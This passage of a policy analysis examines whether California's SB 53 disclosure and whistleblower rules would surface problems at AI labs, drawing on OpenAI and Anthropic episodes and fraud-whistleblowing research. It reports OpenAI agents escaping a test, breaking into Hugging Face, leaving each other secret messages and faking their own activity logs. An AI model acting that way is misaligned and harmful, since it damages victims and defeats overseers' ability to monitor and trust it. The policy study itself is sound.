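Many exits also have ordinary explanations. Leike described a disagreement over strategy and soon joined Anthropic, where he could continue the same research. Schulman also moved to Anthropic. AI safety researchers have good offers from competitors, and they may believe a rival company is a better place to do their work. Leaving for a rival AI developer is fairly good evidence of dissatisfaction with OpenAI, but weak evidence that someone expects a catastrophe and wants nothing more to do with the technology.

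The best reply to these doubts is that some people left even though they expected to lose a lot of money. Coxon resigned two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", he said. Kokotajlo expected to lose most of his family's wealth when he refused OpenAI's exit agreement. It is hard to dismiss either of them as seeking attention or a higher salary.

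Some of Robinson's critics online made the opposite complaint. They suggested that people who leave AI companies on grounds of conscience should have to disclose how many shares they own and have sold, since acting on principle is easier for someone who is already rich. The request is fair, but the disclosures wouldn't show whether Robinson's criticisms are right.

Giving up a fortune to leave a lab is good evidence that someone is sincere, much weaker evidence that they are right, and very little evidence that they know something the public doesn't. They might leave because of a secret test result, or because of a forecast based entirely on published papers. Coxon's public reasons look more like such a forecast. The fact that Hubinger and Marks agreed with him arguably supports his case more than the money he gave up, since both still worked at Anthropic while it was preparing to sell shares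 and had reasons to reassure investors.

Public resignations are also poor evidence that companies silence their staff. Coxon's post drew over 115 million views, Robinson wrote for a national magazine, and two current Anthropic employees publicly discussed human extinction. Leike criticised OpenAI before the company had released anyone from its non-disparagement clause. These cases can't show how many people a contract silenced, because those people would not appear among them.

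Vague reasons for leaving are harder to interpret. A departing researcher may speak only of "culture" because confidentiality duties forbid the details, or because there are no details to give. Later testimony under oath is one way to tell. William Saunders told senators about OpenAI's security holes seven months after he resigned, which gives some support to the idea that departing staff hold back important facts. Campbell gave general reasons for leaving in 2024, then described the unapproved GPT-4 test in India in court in 2026. Her testimony gives the idea little support, because Kokotajlo had already made that test public.

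Current employees may be the most reluctant to speak. Korbak and colleagues wrote that before OpenAI dismissed them, its staff could disagree openly and raise safety concerns, and that the company had encouraged them to consult outside experts. They believe their former colleagues are now afraid to do the same. If they are right, the 2026 dismissals may discourage more reports than the resignations prompted.

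## Would disclosure duties have brought out the same facts?

SB 53's disclosure duties would probably not have made OpenAI reveal the best-known facts of 2024. Insiders revealed them, mostly by talking to reporters. By contrast, in 2026, the law's first year, the three main disputes over what AI companies disclosed began with the victim of an attack, a watchdog group comparing published documents, and an outside reviewer. There is no public sign that an employee's report started any of them.

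### Why facts stay inside a company

Some facts stay inside a company because no rule requires it to disclose them. Lawmakers can fix this by broadening the disclosure rules. For example, SB 53 requires companies to report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. Without that condition, they would also have to report an AI agent that escapes and breaks into another company's computers.

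Disclosure duties require lawmakers to guess in advance which facts will matter. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) proposes letting an agency adjust the reporting rules as it learns, adding new kinds of event and dropping familiar ones. SB 53 gives no agency that power. The Department of Technology's yearly recommendations concern which models and companies the law covers, not which incidents companies must report.

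Other facts stay hidden because a company omits or misstates something it has a duty to disclose. A wider duty doesn't help, because the company writes the disclosure and holds the evidence that would show it to be wrong. A fine deters the company only if it expects someone to find out. Even then, SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company that counts as a large frontier developer.

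SB 53's exception for good-faith statements applies only if the statement was also reasonable, so the Attorney General can defeat the exception by showing that the statement was either insincere or unreasonable. Either way, he needs to know what the company's staff knew when they wrote it. That evidence is in test logs, internal messages and people's memories.

Redactions make checking harder still. A reader of a redacted report can see that something is missing but can't tell whether it is a trade secret or an embarrassing test result. The company must publish a justification, but only in as much detail as the reason for the redaction allows, and SB 53 doesn't require the company to send the full text to the state. The public also never sees the summaries of risks from internal use. Companies submit these in confidence through a channel that the Office of Emergency Services describes in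 *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

William Saunders testified that hundreds of OpenAI engineers could have stolen the company's most advanced models. SB 53 now requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased model weights from insiders as well as outsiders. If OpenAI had published a reassuring description at the time, an engineer with access to the systems could have known it was misleading, but someone reading it on the company's website could not.

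An accurate document can also hide a disagreement among the people who did the work. Suppose five biologists test a model, three think it is too dangerous to release, and the company's leaders side with the other two. The company could publish an accurate summary of the tests and its official conclusion, and SB 53 does not require it to mention that anyone objected.

The Legislature could require companies to publish dissenting opinions, but managers would then have a reason to discourage staff from writing them down. Arnold and Llerena describe a similar problem with risk assessments. If a company must report only the assessments it carries out, and the law sets no minimum standard for them, the company has an incentive to do fewer or to do them badly. SB 53 has a similar weakness, because the summaries of internal-use risk cover "any assessment" the company makes. The framework requirement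 limits the problem somewhat, since a large developer must say how it assesses these risks and then do what it said.

### The 2024 episodes under SB 53's rules

To test the law against the events of 2024, the table assumes that SB 53 had always applied in full to OpenAI and its models. OpenAI never published how much computing power it used to train GPT-4 or GPT-4o, so either model might fall below the law's threshold of 10^26 operations. The company's revenue was also almost certainly far below the law's $500 million threshold in 2022, when the India test took place.

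| Episode | Would SB 53 have required OpenAI to reveal it? | Could an outsider have spotted the omission? | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit agreements | No. None of the duties covers employment or exit contracts | No. The agreements were themselves confidential | Former employees gave documents to Piper |
| GPT-4 test in India without prior approval | Possibly, if the test counted as deployment or OpenAI's framework required approval | Unlikely. Users saw strange behaviour but couldn't tell which model they had or who had approved it | Kokotajlo told The New York Times, and Campbell later testified about it |
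| Hurried tests of GPT-4o | No. OpenAI would have had to summarise the results, but not say how long the tests took | No | Three people told The Washington Post, and OpenAI confirmed much of it |
| 2023 break-in | No. The hacker took no model weights, and nobody was hurt | No | Two anonymous sources told The New York Times |
| Unmet pledge of 20% of computing power | No, unless the pledge was in the framework or OpenAI later claimed to be keeping it | No. OpenAI did not publish how it divided its computing power | People familiar with the team told Fortune |

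The India test is the hardest to classify. Under SB 53, a company deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use or for combination with other software. Giving GPT-4 to Microsoft for its Bing search engine seems to meet that definition, so OpenAI would have had to publish a transparency report by then. But the definition excludes access mainly for developing or evaluating a model, and OpenAI could have argued that a limited trial was an evaluation.

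As for the missing approval, skipping the joint safety board's review would have broken the law if OpenAI's framework had promised that the board would review every model before release. OpenAI might have replied that Microsoft started the test. If the transparency report had left out the board, an outsider could not have learned from it that anything had gone wrong.

With GPT-4o, OpenAI could have met its disclosure duties without mentioning the compressed schedule. It did roughly this in its later submission to the OECD, which left out the rushed final week. SB 53 would have covered the schedule only if OpenAI's framework had set a minimum testing time.

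SB 53's reporting rules would not have covered the 2023 break-in. They count unauthorised access to model weights as an incident only when it results in death or bodily injury, so even if the hacker had copied GPT-4 itself, the theft alone would not have been reportable. A company's framework must describe its security practices for unreleased weights, but it doesn't have to list past security breaches.

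The computing pledge was a promise about the future, and a sincere promise is not a false statement when made. OpenAI would have risked breaking SB 53 only if it had later told the public that the Superalignment team was getting its 20%, or if it had put the pledge in its framework and then not kept it. In the first case, leaders who had turned down the team's requests would have had trouble claiming good faith. A careful lawyer would advise against putting such a pledge in the framework, so SB 53 may discourage companies from making specific promises.

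None of the facts in the table showed that a model was dangerous, so a defender of disclosure duties could reasonably say that the table proves little. A legislature might also decide that the public doesn't need to know how many days a test took. This objection is fair for the testing schedule but less convincing for the break-in and the pledge, which concerned whether OpenAI could protect its technology and how seriously it was working to control that technology.

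In principle, the Legislature could require disclosure of all five. It could make companies report any theft of confidential technical information, or publish the contract terms that limit what former staff may say. But until former employees revealed what was in OpenAI's exit agreements, few people would have thought to require companies to publish such agreements. Insiders' reports are useful partly because lawmakers can learn from them which disclosures to require.

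### How the Hugging Face attack became known

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems and carried out more than 17,000 automated actions, as KQED reported. Five days later, OpenAI said its own models were responsible. According to the California Attorney General's complaint, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. The victim therefore exposed the most serious incident of the year. If nobody at OpenAI knew about the attack while it was happening, no employee could have reported it then, though someone may have noticed earlier warning signs.

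SB 53 played almost no part in bringing out the facts. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told an Assembly hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Pho's article for Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office added that the law is not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

Arnold and Llerena reached a similar but more cautious conclusion in July. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm to people or property on a scale this attack did not reach. The fourth is deception of the developer, which counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The agents were taking a test of hacking ability, but OpenAI had not designed it to provoke an attack on a real company, so Arnold and Llerena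 thought the exception for tests arguably did not apply. They were less sure that the agents had deceived OpenAI, because nobody had yet said whether the agents tried to hide what they were doing.

METR's later investigation found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, so deception is easier to show now than it was in July. The remaining obstacle is showing catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena considered the attack, with its limited financial damage, far short of the mass casualties or billion-dollar losses in the statute. But the statute lists a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight as one route to catastrophe, and hundreds of agents had just carried one out. The state's reading is defensible, but a court could disagree with it.

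Arnold and Llerena argue more broadly that a company often can't know whether an incident involved deception or increased risk until someone has investigated it. An incident report is meant to start that investigation, so it makes little sense to require the findings first.

Even a mandatory report would have given the state very little information. It must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. Officials could not have learned from these details how hard the testing environment was to escape, or whether OpenAI had seen similar behaviour before. OpenAI's voluntary statement was probably more informative and, unlike an incident report, it was public.

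In August, OpenAI asked California to go further and require companies to monitor new models during training and evaluation for events such as breaking into computer systems, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI company, warned that the extra costs could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, though he thought the rules might be necessary anyway. OpenAI had itself argued in 2025 that start-ups can't absorb such costs. The cost objection applies more strongly to compulsory monitoring, which takes staff and computing power, than to a duty to report escapes a company already knows about.

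#### What the state learned, and what it sued over

The Attorney General's office sent OpenAI a subpoena on 30 September. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27 of them. SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report most or all of the others, because they would be reportable only under the same conditions as the Hugging Face attack.

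State investigators therefore learned the number without any known help from an employee, which supports strong investigative powers. They had less success getting the details. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI told Boone that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem, and that every major AI lab had found the same one (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

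Bonta's lawsuit does not appear to rest on SB 53, as the complaint's caption suggests. Xinhua lists only two claims, unfair competition and public nuisance. SB 53 could still apply indirectly, because the unfair-competition law bans "unlawful" business practices and a violation of another statute can count as one. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. SB 53 prohibits breaking such policies if they are part of a published framework, and misleading the public if the statements concern catastrophic risk.

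Attorney General Bonta is asking for $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, while SB 53 allows up to $1 million. If he had clear proof that OpenAI had broken SB 53, the larger penalty would have given him a good reason to base the case mainly on that law. He more likely relied on older, broader laws because they fitted the facts better.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53 had been in force for about five weeks when OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. Sam Altman said it was the first to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that this rating required special safeguards against the model deceiving or sabotaging its developers, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with SB 53 (Nolan, 2026,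 *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

The Midas Project made the allegation by comparing two public documents, OpenAI's framework and the safety report for the new model. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the group explains that it tracks companies' safety policies and looks for violations. This is how SB 53's disclosure duties should work, since the framework contains the promise and the report describes what the company did.

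But the comparison could not settle the matter. OpenAI said the safeguards were necessary only for a model that combined high cybersecurity risk with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report. It also said that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and had relied on substitute tests and the judgment of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. Only someone inside the company knows whether those experts agreed with each other, which an outsider can't learn from reading the framework.

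The good-faith exception would be of limited help to OpenAI because it covers false statements, including statements about compliance, but not the duty to comply. If the framework did require the safeguards, an honest misreading would not excuse their absence. It is also unclear whether OpenAI's clarification was a material change to its framework, which a large developer must publish within 30 days and justify. If a company could reinterpret its framework in a safety report without calling that a change, it could easily avoid this requirement.

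The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said the alleged violation was especially embarrassing because SB 53 lets a company write its own plan and change it as needed, and requires only that the company be honest about following it.

The argument resumed after the attack on Hugging Face. Johnston pointed out that the models responsible had worked independently for days, so OpenAI could no longer cite a lack of autonomy to justify omitting the safeguards. These were later models, so the attack doesn't show that OpenAI was wrong about GPT-5.3-Codex in February.

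Critics also asked whether the newer models had reached the framework's "critical" level, at which OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards. Johnston conceded that the wording left room for dispute, because it refers to finding unknown security flaws "of all severity levels". OpenAI did not answer specific questions about this, according to Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models …* (2026). Nolan described the framework as a voluntary commitment, but SB 53 makes a large developer's published framework binding. In August, OpenAI announced that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks and that it had paused some internal work on Astra.

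### What METR found about Anthropic's August risk report

Anthropic publishes long reports on the risks its models pose, and it discloses much of what is in them voluntarily. One of the risks is that AI could speed up AI research until people can no longer keep up. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

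In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), METR used internal data to estimate how fast Anthropic's models were improving. It estimated that on well-specified tasks they were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, and it attributed most of the increase to AI's help with the research. In a separate review that month, METR concluded that the August report had understated the acceleration.

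The two estimates measure slightly different things. Anthropic compared its speed with a guess about how fast it would be without AI, while METR compared recent progress with earlier progress. METR also looked at October, while the August report covered February to July, so part of the difference may reflect a real change between the two periods. METR's criticism of the August report is still valid, but it is not evidence that anyone at Anthropic lied.

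For the same reason, the understatement probably didn't violate SB 53. Faster research is not itself one of the law's forms of catastrophic risk, though it could contribute to one. Anthropic could also argue that its estimate was sincere and reasonable.

An outside reviewer exposed this problem, which an employee might not have been able to do. METR (2026) had already reviewed the same part of Anthropic's February report in May and expected the company to revise the public version. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR argued that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of the research itself. METR also cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from surveys like the one Anthropic used. If researchers are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work, an individual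 employee had no hidden figure to report.

Anthropic found another of its problems by itself. According to a blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company disclosed in August that one of its classifiers, automated filters meant to catch dangerous content, had an eleven-month gap that the company had not noticed earlier. It changed its rating of chemical and biological risk as a result. Whistleblower protection could have helped during those months only if an employee had noticed the gap.

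These disclosures are encouraging, but they depend on Anthropic's choices. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed how much the company had voluntarily revealed, assuming that "they are not silently omitting the worst of it". METR could test part of that assumption because Anthropic gave it access. The public can't fully check METR's conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. SB 53's rules on justifying redactions apply to documents a company publishes to comply with the law, so they probably don't cover METR's assessment.

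### Could audits and penalties do the work instead?

The events of 2026 give serious reason not to rely on individual employees. A whistleblower has to notice a problem, understand it, and risk a career to report it. An auditor can visit every company every year and examine what it has done, including mistakes that nobody there has recognised. If inspectors could demand any document, and false statements carried large fines, companies would have good reason to tell the truth even if no employee was willing to speak.

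California came close to requiring annual audits by outside firms under SB 1047. SB 53 requires a company only to describe its approach to using outside assessors and to say how far they were involved in testing each model, so a company that used none could comply by saying so. Wiener and Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have left the state better prepared for the Hugging Face attack. They had supported that bill from the start, but they are right that audits could have begun sooner.

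Audits could also have brought out most of the facts in the 2024 episodes. An auditor with full access could have compared the Superalignment team's computing use with the 20% pledge, checked whether the safety board approved the India test before it began, and read the dates of the GPT-4o tests from the logs. The break-in would have been in the company's security files. An audit would have found the exit agreements only if it covered employment contracts as well as safety and security.

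Defenders of whistleblower protection reply that all of these tools depend on tips from insiders. Auditors can't read everything, so they have to know where to look. A prosecutor needs a reason to suspect a false statement, and then proof of what the company knew.

The investigation after the Hugging Face attack partly supports this reply. OpenAI limited METR and Redwood Research, another research group, to events between 26 June and 13 July, although it acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards had been or how well it had responded. Calvin thought the investigators did a good job but said they hardly touched on "OpenAI's organizational failures". An auditor appointed under a law could refuse such limits. Even so, an employee who had seen the activity in May could have told the auditor why the weeks before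 26 June mattered.

The reply is wrong as a general claim, though. The lead came from the victim in the Hugging Face case and from OpenAI's own publications in the case of GPT-5.3-Codex, and METR found the understatement in Anthropic's data. Audits, inspections and penalties need either a lead from some source or enough access to work without one.

Outside leads exist only when a problem leaves a trace outside the lab. An attack has a victim, and a broken promise may contradict a published document, but a worrying test result on an unreleased model may leave nothing an outsider could find. The disputes that became public in 2026 are the ones that left traces, so we can't use them to estimate how many other problems stayed hidden. Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website only in September, about four months after it happened. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan,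 whose committee handled SB 53, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the law.

Audits could therefore replace employees' reports for anything that a company writes down and an auditor has the right to see. They are a much weaker substitute when the important fact is that experienced staff disagreed with a decision, because the auditor has to interview those staff, and they have to feel safe answering. OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, METR's contact at the company, and whatever the true reason, his dismissal may make other employees more careful about what they tell the next reviewer.

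SB 53 offers covered employees little reassurance about speaking to outside auditors, because auditors are not among the people to whom they may safely report a catastrophic danger. A law that required audits would need to protect reports to auditors as well.

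## What do other industries show about employee reports and compulsory disclosure?

Large American companies have had to publish audited accounts since the 1930s, under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Financial fraud cases therefore show what employee reports add to disclosure duties, outside auditors and a regulator. Employees expose more frauds than auditors do, but most frauds are discovered in other ways. There is fairly good evidence that cash rewards increase reporting. The evidence is weaker for legal protection and anonymity, which SB 53 offers instead.

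### Who exposes corporate fraud?

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds between 1996 and 2004 at US companies with more than $750 million in assets. They started with shareholder lawsuits, dropped those that looked frivolous, and read about 800 news articles per case to identify who first exposed the fraud.

In 64 cases, the company's own management or board revealed the fraud. Employees exposed 17% of the other 152, the largest share of any group and about the same as auditors (about 10%) and the SEC (7%) combined. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, and financial analysts exposed about 14% each. Journalists and industry regulators exposed 13% each.

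The true figure for employees may be higher, because the researchers credited a journalist whenever an article named no other source, and some of those cases may have begun with a secret tip from an employee. The sample also leaves out undiscovered frauds, so it can't show how often employees knew about a fraud and kept quiet.

Having inside information made a person or group 15 percentage points more likely to expose a fraud, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers gave more weight to frauds with larger fines and settlements. With that weighting, the share of frauds exposed by journalists rose to 24%. This is mildly encouraging for those who hope outsiders will catch the worst problems at AI companies, but a journalist investigating a large fraud can start from published financial accounts, and there may be nothing comparable for an unreleased model.

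### Does protection from retaliation increase reporting?

The closest precedent for SB 53 is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. It strengthened protection against dismissal and required public companies to set up a confidential, anonymous channel for concerns about accounting, but it offered employees no reward for reporting fraud.

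Dyck and colleagues found no sign that this package worked. Employees' share of the frauds exposed fell from 18% before the Act to 13% afterwards, though employees didn't necessarily report less. The same reforms gave auditors new duties and the SEC a larger budget, and their combined share rose from 11% to 34%, which reduced the share left for everyone else. Of the frauds that neither auditors nor the SEC exposed, employees exposed about a fifth both before and after the Act.

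The data end in 2004, so they would miss an effect that took years to appear. They also give some support to outside audits, since the auditors' share rose from 6% to 24%, but several reforms took effect at almost the same time, and nobody can tell which of them caused the rise.

There is better evidence that the cost of losing a job keeps people quiet. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) studied large increases in unemployment benefits, which reduce the income employees lose if they are fired. After the increases, employees filed more complaints about workplace safety, and regulators found more violations and imposed more penalties. The effect was concentrated in companies where retaliation was more likely.

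This evidence supports SB 53's aim more than its method. An employee can usually collect unemployment benefits without proving that the employer retaliated, but a whistleblower law helps only if the employer fears a lawsuit or the employee wins one. *The Effects of Regulators' Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025) cites an earlier study of 677 retaliation complaints under Sarbanes-Oxley, in which only 2% ended in a ruling for the employee. Some of the others may have settled, but the result is still discouraging because Sarbanes-Oxley already had much the same burden of proof as SB 53.

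### Does anonymity help?

Many whistleblowers want anonymity. Dyck and colleagues give two figures, 37% and 45%, for the share of employee whistleblowers who concealed their identity. Neither figure measures how many of them would have stayed silent without anonymity.

An anonymous channel also works only if employees trust it. Heese and Leonelli cite a 2023 survey of almost 4,000 employees, in which 59% thought their identity would come out even if they reported anonymously, and about 28% had seen or experienced a case in which an anonymous whistleblower was exposed. At an AI company, managers might guess who wrote an unsigned report if only a few people had seen the test result it described.

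### Do cash rewards work better?

Under the federal False Claims Act, a private person can sue a company for defrauding the government and keep 15–30% of the money recovered. Healthcare companies receive a lot of government money, so their employees have more chances to earn these rewards. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the healthcare frauds in their sample, compared with 14% in other industries. Three whistleblowers with settled cases received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million.

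Healthcare differs from other industries in many ways, so the rewards may not explain the whole gap. *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) used a stronger design, examining more than 5,000 False Claims Act lawsuits and three appeals-court decisions that increased the financial incentives in some parts of the country but not others. Whistleblowers filed 6.9% more lawsuits in the affected courts. The Department of Justice spent 36.5% longer investigating the average allegation there, and a larger share of cases ended in a settlement. The 6.9% increase came from strengthening an existing reward, so introducing one where none existed might have a larger effect.

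Rewards may also deter fraud. Since 2011 the SEC has paid whistleblowers 10–30% of the money it collects in successful cases with penalties above $1 million. Berger and Lee compared companies already exposed to similar state laws with companies that were not, and estimate that the programme reduced the probability of fraud by 12–22% at the newly exposed companies. They measured fraud with a score of how likely a company is to have manipulated its accounts, not a count of proven frauds. The programme also came with legal protections, so the reduction may not be due to money alone. But they found that the state laws deterred more fraud where the rewards were larger.

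A report can also change the behaviour of the company it concerns. Wilde, in *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting*, found that after a whistleblower's allegation, companies misreported their finances less than comparable companies did. The reduction lasted at least two years beyond the year of the allegation.

California couldn't get the same results just by adding a similar reward to SB 53. A 30% share of the law's maximum penalty would be $300,000 per violation, while the average SEC award has been about $4 million. An AI researcher may have more than that at stake in equity. A reward based on penalties would also pay nothing to an employee who reported a danger that broke no law.

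Publicity is a cheaper way to encourage reports. The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued press releases about violations only when the fine exceeded a set amount. Heese and Leonelli used that cutoff to compare otherwise similar places, and their preliminary results cover 554 press releases between 2003 and 2023. After a release, tips about nearby facilities in the same industry rose by about 15%, OSHA inspections by about 14%, and violations found by 21%.

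The press releases told employees that OSHA accepted tips and would act on them, without changing the legal protections or the rewards. The effect came mostly from releases that mentioned the whistleblower programme, and it faded after about six months. It was also concentrated far from OSHA's offices, where inspectors visit less often, which suggests that tips matter most when official monitoring is limited. California has no inspectors who routinely visit AI companies, so publicising successful reports might be especially useful there.

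### What did insiders add in the tobacco and Enron cases?

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* uses the tobacco industry to show what can happen when companies keep their research on risks to themselves. By the 1950s, independent studies had linked smoking to lung cancer. The tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, but in public they emphasised uncertainty. The first federal regulation, in 1966, required a one-line warning that smoking "may be hazardous to your health" but did not make the companies publish what they knew.

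The Working Group credits lawsuits with exposing the tobacco companies' evidence. The litigation ended in a 1998 settlement with 52 state and territory attorneys general, which cost the companies an estimated $200–240 billion over 25 years. Insiders also helped, most famously Jeffrey Wigand, a former research executive at Brown & Williamson. But the tobacco case supports disclosure duties and strong investigative powers more than it supports relying on employees, because the companies had the damaging evidence in their files and no rule required them to publish it.

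Independent scientists had already found the danger of smoking, so insiders could mainly add proof that the companies knew about it. The Working Group's energy case is similar. Oil companies' internal climate projections matched those of academics, but the companies stressed uncertainty in public. With an unreleased AI model, an employee may be the only source of evidence about the danger itself, as well as about what managers knew.

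If a tobacco company scientist had taken research linking smoking to cancer to the government in the 1950s, a law that protects only reports of violations would not have helped the scientist, because cigarettes were legal. SB 53's definition of a catastrophe also would not cover a danger that kills people one at a time, as smoking does.

Enron had to publish audited accounts, so it is a better test of whether insiders are still necessary when disclosure is compulsory. Dyck and colleagues credit the Texas edition of The Wall Street Journal with starting the scandal, rather than Sherron Watkins, the Enron vice president usually remembered as the whistleblower. In their view, an insider who discloses internal information after that point speeds up a process someone else began.

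In other cases an employee found the problem first. The researchers describe, for example, an employee at Northeast Utilities, a New England power company, who encountered management's misconduct while trying to maintain safety standards. AI safety researchers are in a similar position, since they could discover a problem in the course of their ordinary work.

### What does reporting cost?

Retaliation is common even where the law forbids it. In Dyck and colleagues' sample, 82% of the employees who gave their names said they were fired, resigned under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed, though there were only 17 such employees. Dey and colleagues examined a much larger group who sued under the False Claims Act, and only 21% of the cases involved no retaliation. More than a third of these whistleblowers said their employer had fired them. These are the employees'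 own accounts in lawsuits, so they may overstate how often companies retaliate.

Whistleblowers' long-term income losses were smaller than stories of ruined careers suggest. Dey and colleagues compared whistleblowers with similar coworkers and estimated that the whistleblowers' incomes were 7–9% lower up to ten years later, or about $5,500 to $6,500 a year. The estimate is rough because it is based on typical incomes in the neighbourhoods where these people lived. Rank-and-file employees bore most of the loss. The expected reward was about $140,000, enough to cover more than 20 years of lost income.

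SB 53 offers no reward for reporting, so an employee who suffers retaliation would have to recover the loss in court. AI researchers are in demand and might find another job quickly, but they could still lose equity worth far more than a few years of reduced salary.

Stronger protection may also hurt employees who never report anything. Cho, Rhee and Kretschmer (2025) found in *Protected but Punished?* that companies with a history of misconduct may cut wages when whistleblower protection strengthens. They attribute the lower wages largely to secrecy terms such as non-disclosure agreements. AI companies compete hard for researchers, so they are less likely to cut pay, but they might still tighten confidentiality terms, because SB 53 bans only those that block protected reports.

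#### Unfounded reports

Studies of whistleblower rewards found little sign that they lead to baseless accusations, though rewards should make these more common. Critics of whistleblower laws worry that such accusations will waste investigators' time and harm innocent companies. In healthcare, where rewards are common, Dyck and colleagues found that a smaller share of shareholder lawsuits was frivolous than in other industries. Dey and colleagues found that better rewards did not mainly produce meritless cases or make employees less likely to raise the problem inside the company first.

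SB 53 offers no reward and requires reasonable cause for a protected report, so it is unlikely to prompt many accusations for profit. But its protections could tempt an employee who expects to be fired for poor work to report a supposed danger, making the dismissal legally riskier. We can't tell from studies of cash rewards how common that would be.

### How far does the comparison with AI go?

Researchers who study fraud rarely have a verdict, even though fraud has a legal definition and investigators can usually check an allegation against records of past transactions. Dyck and colleagues call their cases alleged frauds because companies almost always settled without admitting wrongdoing, though a large settlement is still some evidence that the accusation had merit.

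An employee who reports that a model could cause a catastrophe is making a forecast. If no catastrophe follows, the employee may have been wrong, the company may have fixed the problem because of the warning, or everyone may have been lucky. A regulator has no simple way to tell which of these happened, so we can't measure the quality of such reports as we can for reports of fraud.

The evidence from fraud applies much better to reports that a company has violated its published framework or made a false statement about risk, because a court can decide whether the company did either.

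Timing also matters more for AI than for fraud. An employee who exposes a fraud after several years can still help investors recover some of their money, but exposing a dangerous model after it has killed thousands of people is far less useful. That is a reason to encourage earlier, less certain warnings about AI and to accept that more of them will be mistaken.

Workplace safety is in some ways closer to AI safety than fraud is, because an employee can report a hazard before anyone gets hurt. But an OSHA inspector can visit the site and check it against detailed safety rules. California has few such rules for frontier models, so officials may have to rely on the company's own experts to judge a warning.

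The small number of AI companies will also make SB 53's effect hard to measure. Heese and Leonelli had records of more than a million tips to OSHA. If California received ten reports a year from AI employees, a 15% increase would add one or two, too few to distinguish from chance.

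## Would the employees in these cases have been protected, before SB 53 or under it?

Most of the employees would not have been protected under either law. Kokotajlo and the signatories of the "right to warn" letter wanted to speak to the public, and neither California's older whistleblower law nor SB 53 protects that. SB 53 would have most helped an employee who told the Attorney General about the unapproved GPT-4 test in India, but only if OpenAI had promised in its published framework to get approval first. An outside evaluator would have had almost no protection under either law.

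### Did existing law already cover these reports?

Business groups told lawmakers that existing law protected employees. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) quotes a letter from the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations, which complained that SB 53 rewrote "already robust" protections for just one industry. They cited section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which protects reports of violations, section 6310, on unsafe working conditions, and the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act. They preferred to tie protection to illegal acts because they thought this gave everyone a clear line. They argued that researchers often disagree about what is risky, so a phrase like "specific and substantial danger" is "inherently subjective".

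The two extra laws add little protection. Section 6310 covers worker safety, but a model that helps someone make a pathogen mainly endangers people outside the company. Sarbanes-Oxley is mainly a law against defrauding shareholders, although the business groups described it as protecting people who report dangers to public health. It applies mostly to companies with publicly traded securities, and OpenAI had none in 2024. Sayidali and colleagues point out that the federal Whistleblower Protection Act uses a "substantial and specific danger" test but covers only government employees.

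The Working Group had already answered the main objection by noting that dangerous conduct may be lawful. Sayidali and colleagues give a newer, hypothetical example, in which an OpenAI employee realises before the attack on Hugging Face that a model could break out of its test environment, and warns the government. A badly secured test does not obviously break any law, so it is unclear whether the usual rules would have protected the employee.

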